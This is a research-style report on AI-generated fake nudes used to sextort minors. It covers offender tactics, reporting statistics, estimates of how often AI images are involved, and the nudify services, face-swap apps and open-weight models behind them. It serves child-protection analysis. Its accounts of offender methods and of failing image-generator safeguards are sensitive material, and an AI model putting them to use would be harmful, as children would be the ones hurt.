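# Technical and legal defenses against generative AI sextortion of minors

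## What is sextortion, and what do image generators change?

Sextortion is threatening to share a sexual image of someone unless they send money, send more images or do something else, such as stay in a relationship. The psychologist Michael Seto points out in UNICEF's *What is sextortion?* that the offender is often someone the young person already knows, for instance a boyfriend who has kept the pictures.

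Between 2013 and 2016, 78% of the sextortion reports made to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) concerned girls, and only 7% of offenders asked for money. In early 2022, NCMEC's CyberTipline, the national channel for reports of child sexual exploitation, began receiving many reports of a different kind. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by NCMEC and Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, examined reports from 2020 to 2023. Most were of financial sextortion, in which the blackmailer wants money. In the reports that gave the victim's age and gender, 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17. Of the reports that indicated where the offender was, 47% pointed to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire.

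The older form of sextortion persists. Coercion by a partner or schoolmate tends to be reported to local police, if it is reported at all, so a national hotline receives few reports of it. In Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, the most common demand was still for more sexual images (39% of victims). Offenders demanded money from 22% of all victims and 36% of male victims.

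In both forms, the blackmailer needed an image, and getting one usually took the child's cooperation. With an image generator, the blackmailer can make one without that cooperation. How much this matters depends on the stage of a case at which the image appears.

### How a financial case runs

The blackmailer nearly always makes contact first. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18, and 91% of the victims who had met the offender only online said the offender had contacted them first. In US reports that name a place of first contact, Instagram (45%) and Snapchat (32%) were the most common. The offender may open simply by claiming that the app recommended the child's profile.

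Next the blackmailer gains the child's trust. The account seems to belong to an attractive person of about the child's age. After some flirting, the blackmailer suggests moving to another app, most often Snapchat, followed by Google's messaging services and WhatsApp. Several of these apps offer end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient, and not the company that carries the conversation, read a message. NCMEC's Lauren Coffren describes the move to another app as immediate in Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026).

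The supposed girl then typically sends a nude and asks for one back. Thorn and NCMEC found that 69% of reports don't describe how the blackmailer got the image. Of the rest, 82% showed signs of such an exchange, about 6% showed signs of hacking, and 11% involved an image that was fake or showed someone else. Some children may not have meant to send a lasting image. In Thorn's survey, 32% of victims said the offender had taken a screenshot of a disappearing message.

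Among the Australian victims, 46% received the threat less than a day after first contact. The blackmailer threatens to send the picture to the child's family, friends and school, and identical sentences appear in many reports. In 38% of reports with chat logs, the blackmailer exaggerated the consequences, for example by claiming that the picture would ruin the child's life. Some tell the child that sending the nude was itself a crime, which would frighten only a minor. Others set a countdown or insist that the child stay on the call, which leaves the child little time to find an adult.

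The median amount blackmailers demanded in the NCMEC reports was $390, and the median payment was $100, so they seem to start high and accept less. Gift cards and the payment app Cash App each account for about a quarter of the payment methods mentioned. The Associated Press also found blackmailers using PayPal accounts that belonged to money mules, people who pass on funds for someone else.

Paying often does not end the blackmail. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) follows one boy who sent a photograph, then $500, and then asked whether they were done. The blackmailer, who turned out to be a student in Lagos, answered, "Not just yet." In the NCMEC reports, 27% of victims who mentioned paying also mentioned further demands. In a Canadian study of Reddit posts, the figure was 93%. Neither figure is a true rate, since a child who paid once and heard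 nothing more has less reason to file a report or write a post. Thorn and NCMEC advise victims in general not to pay, to block the account and to report it to both the platform and NCMEC.

Blackmailers carry out their threat to publish the picture in a minority of cases. Of 1,837 reports in which the blackmailer named a platform where the picture would appear, 102 included confirmation that it had been spread. The true number may be higher, because a child may not know that the picture was spread. Still, a blackmailer who wants money has little to gain from publishing, because he can then no longer use the threat to demand payment.

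### The tools and the images

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description, another picture, or both. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see requests and block them. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machine, where the developer can't see the requests.

A nudify service is an app, site or bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It needs only one ordinary photograph and takes a few minutes. The main difference from the face-swapping programs of the 2010s is that customers need no technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that those earlier programs took expertise and gave uneven results.

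A fake nude of a real 15-year-old can be both child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and different laws and removal systems apply to each. CSAM means images or video of the sexual abuse or sexualization of a person under 18, including generated material where the law says so. NCII means an intimate image of a real, identifiable person that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Ding and colleagues also count the threat to make or share such an image as NCII.

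### Four uses of AI

In June 2023, the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* warned that since April more sextortion victims had been reporting fakes. Blackmailers had made these from pictures on social media, images the victims sent on request, or video chats. They demanded either payment or real sexual images, and the FBI told victims that complying guaranteed nothing. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a guide from a US training center for police and others who work with victims, includes generated images in its definition of the crime.

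The simplest way to use an image generator for sextortion is to make a fake from a public photograph. The blackmailer can then open with the threat, without first feigning romance or exchanging pictures. In *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios about children whose first contact with a scammer was a sexual image made from their own profile picture. They had never sent anyone a photo. The Star's *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail*, an AFP story from July 2025, describes a 16-year-old in Kentucky who died by suicide. His parents then found texts demanding $3,000 to hold back a nude of him that appeared to be AI-generated. His father told CBS News that the blackmailers "don't need the photos to be real."

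Offenders can also use a fake to extract real images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports cases in which a child refused to send a nude, and the offender then generated one and used it to demand more explicit pictures. This may be the most serious of the four changes, because the offender can now threaten a child even if the child refuses to send anything. A child who gives in to the threat also gives the offender a real image, which can't be truthfully dismissed as fake.

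Offenders also alter real images. NCMEC describes people using AI to make new abuse material of the same victims from existing material, so a child whose abuse ended years ago can become a victim again. In an extortion case, the offender may start with a harmless picture that the child sent willingly or a frame from a video call. The child then finds it harder to call the altered image a fake, knowing that part of it is genuine.

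Lastly, AI can produce the blackmailer's false identity, including the profile, its photographs and the conversation. NCMEC lists fake accounts among the risks. The case that AI has changed much is weaker here, because blackmailers were already running the scheme on a large scale with copied scripts and false profiles before good generators were widely available. Generated text and faces make that work easier, whereas generated nudes remove the need to get a real nude image from the victim.

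### Why a fake works when both sides know it is fake

A fake picture can be used for blackmail even if the child and the blackmailer both know it is fake, because the threat depends on what other people will think. The threat works if the child expects classmates or parents to believe the picture, or even to wonder whether it is real. The child has no good way to prove that it is fake, since someone who really had sent a nude might also deny it. McNulty reports that scammers say outright, "No one is going to believe this isn't you." Even a friend who believed the denial would still have seen a realistic sexual picture with the child's face on it.

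Offenders used cruder bluffs before AI-made fakes. In Thorn's survey, 23% of victims said the offender had used a photograph of somebody else and threatened to claim it showed the victim, while 13% reported an AI-made fake. A convincing likeness was therefore never strictly necessary, but it makes the bluff harder to challenge. The Star quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, as saying that convincing fakes are "maybe even as harmful as real images in some cases".

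Shame also helps the blackmailer by keeping the child from telling people who could help. About one in six victims in Thorn's survey had never told anyone about the sextortion or reported it. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) found that preteens often feared shame and judgment, and were less likely than in past years to disclose an online sexual experience.

This is also why the harm begins before any image is published. Under threat, 18% of the surveyed victims sent more sexual images, 15% hurt themselves and 7% paid. Only 12% knew that the offender had spread the image or their personal information. The survey shows that much of the damage comes from what frightened children do in the hours or days after the message arrives. It covered only 285 victims and combined cases involving real and fake images, so it cannot show whether fakes do less harm.

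### Strangers and classmates

Children also make fakes of each other, which is a different problem from sextortion because there may be no demand. According to the AFP story, prosecutors were investigating three minors in the Spanish town of Puertollano for allegedly making AI-generated pornographic content of classmates and teachers and distributing it in their school. In such cases, the harm comes from circulating the picture, and the purpose may be a joke, bullying or revenge.

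A classmate who has a sexual image of someone commits sextortion by threatening to share it unless the victim meets a demand. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender offline, usually as a current or former partner, a friend or someone from school. These offenders asked for money less often than those whom the victim knew only online (17% against 25%), and more often wanted the victim to stay in a relationship or come back to it (36% against 19%). Their victims were also more likely to say that the offender had spread the image or personal information (24% against 6%).

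A defense that works against one kind of offender may therefore do little against the other. A school or the local police can find a classmate, and fast removal matters a great deal because the picture will probably be shared. The stranger may live on another continent and use an invented name, but he needs a messaging account and a way to receive money, and companies can close both.

The table lists the defenses that can act at each stage of a case. If a fake image lets the blackmailer skip a stage, the defenses at that stage do not apply.

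| Stage | What an image generator changes | Defenses that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A public photograph is enough to start from; AI can supply a false profile | Private accounts and friend lists; limits on strangers messaging minors; closing fake accounts |
| Gaining trust | The blackmailer can skip this stage | Warnings about suspicious accounts; detection where the platform can read messages |
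| Getting or making the image | The child need not send anything | For real images, a warning before a child sends a nude; for fakes, refusals in hosted models, controls on open-weight models and bans on nudify services |
| Threat and demand | A child's refusal to send a picture no longer prevents the threat; a fake can force out real images | Blocking and reporting tools; helplines and trusted adults; criminal law |
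| Payment or refusal | Little | Payment firms and gift-card sellers that stop suspicious transfers and close mule accounts; advice not to pay |
| Possible publication | The picture is new, so no list of known images contains it yet | Hash sharing, which matches copies of an image by a short fingerprint; marking of generated images; removal duties |
| Investigation | Police must work out whether a picture shows real abuse | Platforms' reports to NCMEC; labels on generated images; prosecution |

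## How often are generated images used against minors?

No major hotline seems to publish how many sextortion cases involve a blackmailer using a generated image. NCMEC publishes separate totals for financial sextortion and for reports that involve AI, but not for cases that involve both. The best evidence on the AI share comes from surveys of victims and from a British service that lets children report pictures of themselves. Their figures range from 13% to 41%, partly because they measure different things.

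### Reports of financial sextortion

NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, when it averaged 137 a day (NCMEC, 2026). By August 2026 it had received over 40,000 more, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. At that pace, the 2026 total would be at least 60,000.

The number of reports doesn't measure how many children are affected. Companies file most of the reports, and two platforms may report the same case. Other cases go uncounted because the child tells nobody and no company can read the messages. The total also includes cases outside the US, because American companies have to report on their users everywhere. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of reports of all kinds concerned users abroad.

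A change in US law makes the growth harder to interpret. Federal law already required companies to report CSAM once they became aware of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended that duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with a child online in order to commit a sexual offense. It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) shows that trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year, and NCMEC attributes the spike to the Act. Over all of 2025, trafficking reports rose by 323% and enticement reports by 158%, to 1.4 million.

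NCMEC files sextortion under enticement, so the new duty probably raised the sextortion counts as well. The 2025 enticement total includes more than 80,000 sextortion reports, 50,000 of them financial. Still, the daily number of financial reports rose by only 37%, and some of that increase is likely to be real, because counts the Act doesn't affect have also grown. Victims sent the CyberTipline more than 5,700 reports of all kinds in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. In Britain, IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* announced that sextortion reports from children themselves in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total. End-to-end encryption lowers the counts by hiding some cases from the companies that would report them.

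NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the US who died by suicide after financial sextortion. The count is cumulative, not annual, and it is a minimum because a family may never find the messages. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these boys were threatened with a fake image. The death of the 16-year-old in Kentucky, whose blackmailers appear to have used a generated nude, suggests that at least one was.

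### The 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Nearly three quarters of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which found suspected CSAM in datasets for training AI models and filed more than 1.1 million reports. These reports contained nothing about an offender or a victim that investigators could act on. They concern images that might have been used to train a model and are not evidence of what anyone generated with one, so the 2025 total is not a count of generated images of children.

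NCMEC sorts the remaining reports by how AI came into the case:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | More than 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, from other reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating AI CSAM or possessing it | More than 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
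| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million rather than 1.5 million because each row is a minimum and the 1.5 million is rounded. The rows for 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports total 182,000, the number NCMEC gives for reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM.

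The figure of 182,000 is a much better measure of the misuse of image tools than 1.5 million, but it is still a poor measure of blackmail. In four fifths of those reports, the user supplied a file that was already CSAM. Those cases mostly involve children who had already been abused or exploited, whereas a sextortionist can start from a school photograph. Only the 7,000 reports involve people who had made or held generated material.

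None of the categories is for blackmail, and a typical case could easily fall outside all of them. If a blackmailer makes a fake image on his own computer and sends it to a boy through an encrypted app, no AI company sees the image being made. If the boy reports the threat, the report belongs under enticement, and it will count as AI-related only if somebody notes that the image is fake. Companies flag far fewer AI images than NCMEC's own staff do, so that note may well be missing.

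NCMEC's count of identified victims is much smaller. Investigators identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This count also includes cases in which the offender made no demand. It is a minimum, because a child can be counted only after someone recognizes them in the picture.

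Figures from before the Amazon correction still circulate. In September 2025, NCMEC announced 440,419 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024, without breaking them down. Many must have been Amazon's, since all other senders together filed only about 400,000 in the whole year. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why ordinary AI safety methods fit child protection badly, cites the 440,000 to show the scale of AI-generated material. It compares that figure with 7,000 reports "in 2023-2024", which appears to be the number for only half of 2024. NCMEC's total for the two full years is nearly 72,000.

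A November 2026 study by the child-safety research institute Childlight uses a figure much closer to the corrected one. It found that AI-linked reports to a US hotline had risen from 4,700 to over 400,000, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) identifies the data as NCMEC's. Childlight has apparently left out Amazon's 1.1 million reports, since subtracting them from the 1.5 million total leaves about 400,000. Its figure would then still include the 133,000 reports with no clear use of AI and the 12,000 about training data. Because it draws on the same reports as NCMEC's figure, it can't separately confirm that misuse has grown. Childlight also identified gaps in data collection in 103 countries and territories, which is perhaps the more useful finding because it means that the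 American hotline's numbers are often used for places that have none of their own.

### What victims report in surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because they reach children who never reported anything and let researchers ask directly about the image. Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024, and weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race and region. It asked whether anyone had ever "threatened to share a sexual image of you with another person" or to post it online, in order to make them do something. Thorn asked respondents over 18 to answer only for the time before they turned 18. The question defined a sexual image as one, "real or fake", that shows the person nude or mostly nude.

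In the whole sample, 24% said they had been sextorted, as did 20% of those still aged 13 to 17. About 37 of the 285 victims reported an AI-made fake, which is the 13% that Kale and colleagues cite. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 17%.

The 13% is probably too low for cases happening now. Thorn asked victims who had been sextorted more than once to describe the first time, and about half of the victims were already 18 to 20 when they answered. Many of them must have been recalling threats from before realistic generators were easy to use. For example, a 20-year-old who was first threatened at 14 was describing a threat from about 2018.

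The share of young people who have experienced sextortion at all is uncertain. A year earlier, Thorn asked 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 nearly the same question, and only 6% said yes. Thorn thinks sextortion has grown, but also that asking the question at the end of the earlier survey may have lowered the figure. The younger sample would lower it too.

Taken at face value, 13% of 24% means that about 3% of Thorn's respondents had faced blackmail with an AI-made image as minors. FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports another Thorn finding, that one in 17 young people, or about 6%, said they had been victims of fake explicit images made with AI. FOX 13 gives the age range as 13 to 20, while Kale and colleagues give it as 13 to 17. The results suggest that many fakes of young people never come with a demand, which fits the cases among classmates.

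The Australian figure is three times as high. In mid-2024, Wolbers and colleagues recruited 1,953 respondents aged 16 to 18 from commercial online panels. They asked whether anyone had ever threatened to publish or pass on "an intimate or nude image/video of you" unless the respondent met a demand. They identified 220 victims, or 11.3% of the sample. Of these victims, 41.4% said the material was digitally manipulated, 50.9% said it wasn't and 6.8% didn't know. The share reporting manipulated material was 47.2% among victims who knew the offender only online and 32.0% among those who had met the offender in person.

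The 41% counts "manipulated" images, a much broader category than "AI-generated" ones, so it isn't an estimate of AI use, even though Kale and colleagues cite it right after Thorn's 13%. It could include a face pasted onto another body with ordinary photo software, or a real nude with the child's name and school added. The published study gives no question wording that would exclude such cases. The 32% among victims who had met the offender in person also suggests a broad reading, because a former partner often already has a real picture.

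The dates make it unlikely that all of the manipulated material was made with AI. Of the victims, 71% said the most recent extortion happened more than a year before the survey, or before about mid-2023. Only 60 victims had experienced extortion in the last year, but 91 reported manipulated material. Even if every recent case involved manipulation, about 30 of the older ones must have too. Some offenders in those older cases may have used early nudify services, but the FBI only began warning of a rise in such fakes in June 2023.

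Thorn told its respondents that fake images counted, whereas the Australian question referred to an image "of you". Someone who had never sent a nude and was threatened with an entirely fake one might therefore have answered no and been left out of the 220. This means the 41% is not a strict upper limit on the use of AI, though it is much more likely to be too high than too low. Wolbers and colleagues also advise caution in generalizing from their online panels. About a quarter of the eligible panel members invited completed the survey.

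### What the Canadian and British hotlines see

Hotline staff read the messages and see the images, so they may notice a change before it appears in surveys. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, reports on an October 2026 alert from Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline for online child sexual exploitation. The tipline says offenders are "increasingly bypassing" the need to get a real sexual image and are instead making a fake, often from a profile picture alone. Teens told Cybertip.ca that the photos had come from services such as Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord, and many of the teens had paid.

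NCMEC described the same shift in September 2025. The agreement between two hotlines is decent evidence that the practice is growing, but neither gave a figure. "Increasingly" could describe a rise from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 50%. Hotline staff have also been looking harder for fakes since 2023, and would find more of them for that reason alone.

Britain has counts from Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. Under-18s can use it to report sexual images of themselves that are online or might end up there. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, 397 of the 1,894 reports the IWF received in 2025 (21%) involved faked imagery. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* puts the number for the first six months of 2026 at 420, so the monthly rate has roughly doubled.

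The children themselves say that the image is fake, but there is no sign that these reports are weaker than the rest. According to the safeguarding board ESCB, by the end of June 2026 the service had confirmed CSAM and acted in 268 of 420 reports with suspected fakes. That is 64%, close to the 62% of all submissions that led to action in 2025.

The AI share of sextortion could differ greatly from 21%, because the fakes include images edited without AI, and the reports include leaks and bullying as well as blackmail. The IWF says that 95% of its sextortion reports in 2026 involved boys, while NCMEC says that the fakes circulating in high schools mostly harm girls. If British schools are similar, many of the faked images at Report Remove may come from girls who weren't being blackmailed, and the share among blackmail cases would then be below 21%. The share could also be higher, if blackmailers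 have adopted AI tools faster than classmates have.

The IWF's better-known annual counts instead cover CSAM that its analysts find online. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024. The apparent growth rate depends on the unit. The total number of AI images and videos rose by 14% (Desmarais, 2026), while the number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491 (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). According to a later IWF statement, it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

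AI-generated material is a small part of what the IWF handles. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, it made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the organization recorded in 2025 and about 5% of the videos. The 491 reports compare with 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The true shares are probably higher, because IWF analysts often recognize an image as synthetic only when they already know the victim. They would have more trouble recognizing the fakes that sextortionists make, which show children who have never appeared in abuse material before.

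Even a perfect count of illegal AI images online would not measure how often AI is used in sextortion. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed in 2025, whereas the victims in its sextortion reports are nearly all boys. Blackmailers send fake images in private messages and rarely publish them, so analysts searching the web have little chance of finding them. A low share of AI images in such counts is therefore not evidence that AI is rare in sextortion.

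### A range for the AI share

On this evidence, plausibly about 10% to 40% of sextortion cases against minors involve an AI-made or AI-altered image. The lower end is based on Thorn's 13%, reduced slightly to allow for sampling error. It is the only one of these figures that comes from a question specifically about AI. The upper end is based on the Australian 41%, which would be right only if nearly all the manipulation was done with AI, or if AI use has since grown enough to make up the difference.

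The lower half of the range has more support. The British 21% includes edits made without AI, and crude substitutes were already fairly common in the financial sextortion reports of 2020 to 2023, before generators improved. But the current share may be higher than the American and Australian surveys suggest, because both date from 2024 and asked about experiences that were often years old, and hotlines have reported more fakes since. About one in five seems a reasonable guess for late 2026, though it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

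If this range holds for NCMEC's 50,000 financial sextortion reports from 2025, between 5,000 and 20,000 of them would involve an AI-made image. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the surveys also cover threats from partners and schoolmates, and because victims who report may differ from those who don't. Even at the top of the range, most sextortion of minors probably involves a real image or a bluff without AI. Defenses that act only on image generators would not affect those cases.

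Existing reporting systems and surveys could provide better data. NCMEC could record for each sextortion report whether the image was real, altered or wholly generated, and whether the child had sent anything. Its report form has let companies flag individual files as AI-generated since October 2023, but the flag doesn't show how the blackmailer used the file. Survey researchers could ask about the most recent case and its date, and offer separate answers for a fake made from an ordinary photo, an altered nude and a picture of someone else. Thorn's 2025 survey covers both deepfake nudes and sextortion, so Thorn may be able to report how far the two overlap. Report Remove could provide the quickest answer, because the IWF already counts the reports that involve sextortion and those that involve suspected fakes, and would only have to publish how many involve both.

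## Which tools produce the images?

A blackmailer can get a fake nude of a child from a mainstream AI assistant, from a nudify service or face-swap app, or from an open-weight model on his own computer. No study seems to have measured which of these tools sextortionists use. Nudify services and face-swap apps are the most likely source because they require only one photograph and no skill, but this is an inference from research on other kinds of abuse, mostly of adult women.

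### How the tools differ

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini make and edit pictures with hosted models. Their providers try to block sexual images of real people, but the blocks sometimes fail. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people used both assistants to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, and xAI's Grok made thousands of sexualized images of adults and children around the start of 2026. When a block fails, the provider can tighten its filters and close the user's account.

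A nudify service connects a simple upload page to an image model. Its operator could also block requests, but has little reason to because its business is making nudes. *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that a growing number of these services can also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

Someone with more skill can instead download an open-weight model and run it privately, often with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a particular subject or style. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that developers can ask for contact details and agreement to a set of rules before the download, but can't enforce those rules afterwards.

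A trained model is essentially a file, so people can run a copy of an open-weight model without its developer seeing how they use it. One person can load it on a home computer, and a company can load the same model on rented servers, add a web page and a payment form, and charge for each picture. The company's customers pay to avoid setting the model up themselves.

It is uncertain how many nudify services use open-weight models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online extremism and abuse, states in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that the services typically run on such models, including Stable Diffusion and Flux. That is plausible, since those models are free and no outside provider can block the requests. But Ding and colleagues note that the services don't name their models, and they knew of no study that had identified them. If ISD is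 right, shutting down a service removes its web page but leaves the model available to the next operator.

### Visitors to nudify sites

ISD found 181 nudify sites by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for common terms and by following links from social media posts. The web-traffic firm SimilarWeb estimated that the sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, with over 9 million going to the busiest site. Counting repeat visits, the ten busiest sites alone had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month.

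The 40 million figure probably overstates the number of people who made nudes. Someone who tried three sites may count three times. ISD also included face-swap sites, clothes-changing tools and general image editors if they lacked safeguards, and many visitors to those sites may have wanted something harmless. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports a little over 10 million visits to ten of the leading nudify sites in October 2025, about a fifth of the monthly traffic to ISD's top ten. ISD's broader range of sites probably explains much of the gap.

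However, ISD had no traffic data for 21 of the sites it studied, and its total leaves out phone apps and bots on the messaging service Telegram. It made no images itself, for legal and ethical reasons, so it relied on what the sites offered and claimed.

Growth is harder to establish. ISD compares its total with a 2023 investigation by the research firm Graphika, which found 24 million unique visitors in one month. Graphika covered only 34 providers, so counting more sites could account for much of the increase. Indicator found that traffic to its ten sites rose by just 4% in the six months to October 2025, so use of the leading sites was large but fairly steady by then.

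The sites do little to keep children from using them to make fakes of classmates. Of the 163 that ISD could reach from Britain, two verified that the user was an adult and 61 asked the user to click a button saying so. The other 100 did neither.

### Face-swap apps

Many tools that can make a fake nude don't advertise it. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let a user combine any two pictures. In each app they tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone. Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) allowed all four swaps, 16 allowed some and 30 allowed none.

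The researchers supplied the nude body, so the 70% is roughly the share of apps with no working filter for nudity in uploaded pictures, not the share that will undress a photograph on request. Such a filter is evidently feasible, since 30 apps blocked every attempt. The test images showed adults, but an app that doesn't check for nudity at all seems unlikely to reject a child's face.

The failure rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's, and popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the difference between the stores, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content and Apple has no specific rule of this kind.

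None of the store descriptions mentioned nudity, so a store that searches listings for suspicious words would miss all 109 apps. It would have to test the apps, as the researchers did. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this use and that neither the app developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

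### What people do with open-weight models

The evidence on open-weight models comes from the files people share and the pictures they post. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analyzed the public data attached to models on Civitai, a large model-sharing site. By December 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Four fifths of these models were LoRAs. The researchers also labeled a separate set of models by hand. Roughly 2,000 of those depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

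These are the "almost 35,000" models that other work often cites. Each can depict a particular real person, but people don't necessarily use it for nudes. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". Ding and colleagues describe a majority as sexual, which the tags don't support. These percentages could well be too low, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, so they couldn't check.

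They also found no models built to make photorealistic images of minors. A model of one person is poorly suited to most sextortion anyway, because making it requires a set of photographs of that person, and a blackmailer with many targets may have only a profile picture of each.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from an anonymous forum board where users ask strangers to make sexual images from a photograph. Using mainly automated classifiers, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of these, compared with 4.7% in earlier work.

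Much of that difference may exist because the main site in the earlier work allowed only celebrities, while this board has no such rule. The 55.8% is also a share of images and videos, not of people, and the classifier that separated celebrities from others correctly labeled 88 of 100 test images. So the comparison can't show how fast abuse of ordinary people has grown. It is good evidence that demand for images of them is large, especially since requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

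Cui and colleagues then used a commercial detector to estimate which models had produced the material. It attributed 42% of the wholly generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to a single open-weight video model. Fakes of celebrities relied more on shared LoRAs. One version of Stable Diffusion, for which people share many LoRAs of famous women, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images and 18% of the others.

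This evidence has two limits. The researchers excluded real photographs in which AI had changed only the clothing because the detector was unreliable for them, but these are the pictures that most resemble what a nudify service produces. Identifying a model also doesn't show where it was running, since a picture from a paid service that runs Stable Diffusion could look the same to a detector as one from a home computer. The forum data therefore show that open-weight models matter a great deal, but not how much of the abuse comes from private installations.

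### What sextortionists probably use

None of these studies sampled sextortionists. ISD and Hawkins et al. mostly describe the abuse of women. Cui et al. sorted the people in the pictures by fame, not age. The users whose posts ISD read wanted sexual gratification, revenge, control or the admiration of other users, whereas a financial sextortionist wants money, usually from a teenage boy.

Research on people who make CSAM for its own sake is not a much better guide to the tools blackmailers use. Mai and colleagues note that a LoRA can make a general model specialize in CSAM, which would suit someone who wants many such images, but a blackmailer needs only one believable picture of a particular child. The victims differ too, since nearly all the illegal AI images the IWF assessed showed girls.

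Financial sextortionists probably use hosted services and phone apps, because they contact many children and move quickly, so a fast, simple tool suits them. The price would hardly deter them, since some services charge as little as $1 a picture and the median payment in NCMEC's reports was $100. Still, a group with one technically able member could run an open-weight model for the rest at little cost per image.

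The victim's sex may also affect the choice of tool. Nudify services advertise mainly with pictures of women, and Ding and colleagues describe an early one that couldn't produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. By contrast, all 109 face-swap apps that failed every test accepted male as well as female images. The case of the boy in Kentucky suggests that at least one available nudify tool can make a convincing nude of a teenage boy.

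The tool is easier to guess when the offender is a classmate or former partner. These offenders are often teenagers with a phone and no special skill, and they would most likely use whatever they find through a web search or an app store. Police could test these guesses by recording what they find on seized devices, since installed apps, browsing history and payment records would often identify the tool.

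### The businesses that nudify services depend on

A paid service needs other companies to bring it customers, keep it online and collect its money. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into 11 categories. Only three are used to make the images: training datasets, models, and the apps or sites people use to access them. The rest include search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors. The researchers didn't measure how much each contributes, but they identified many companies that could refuse to support these services.

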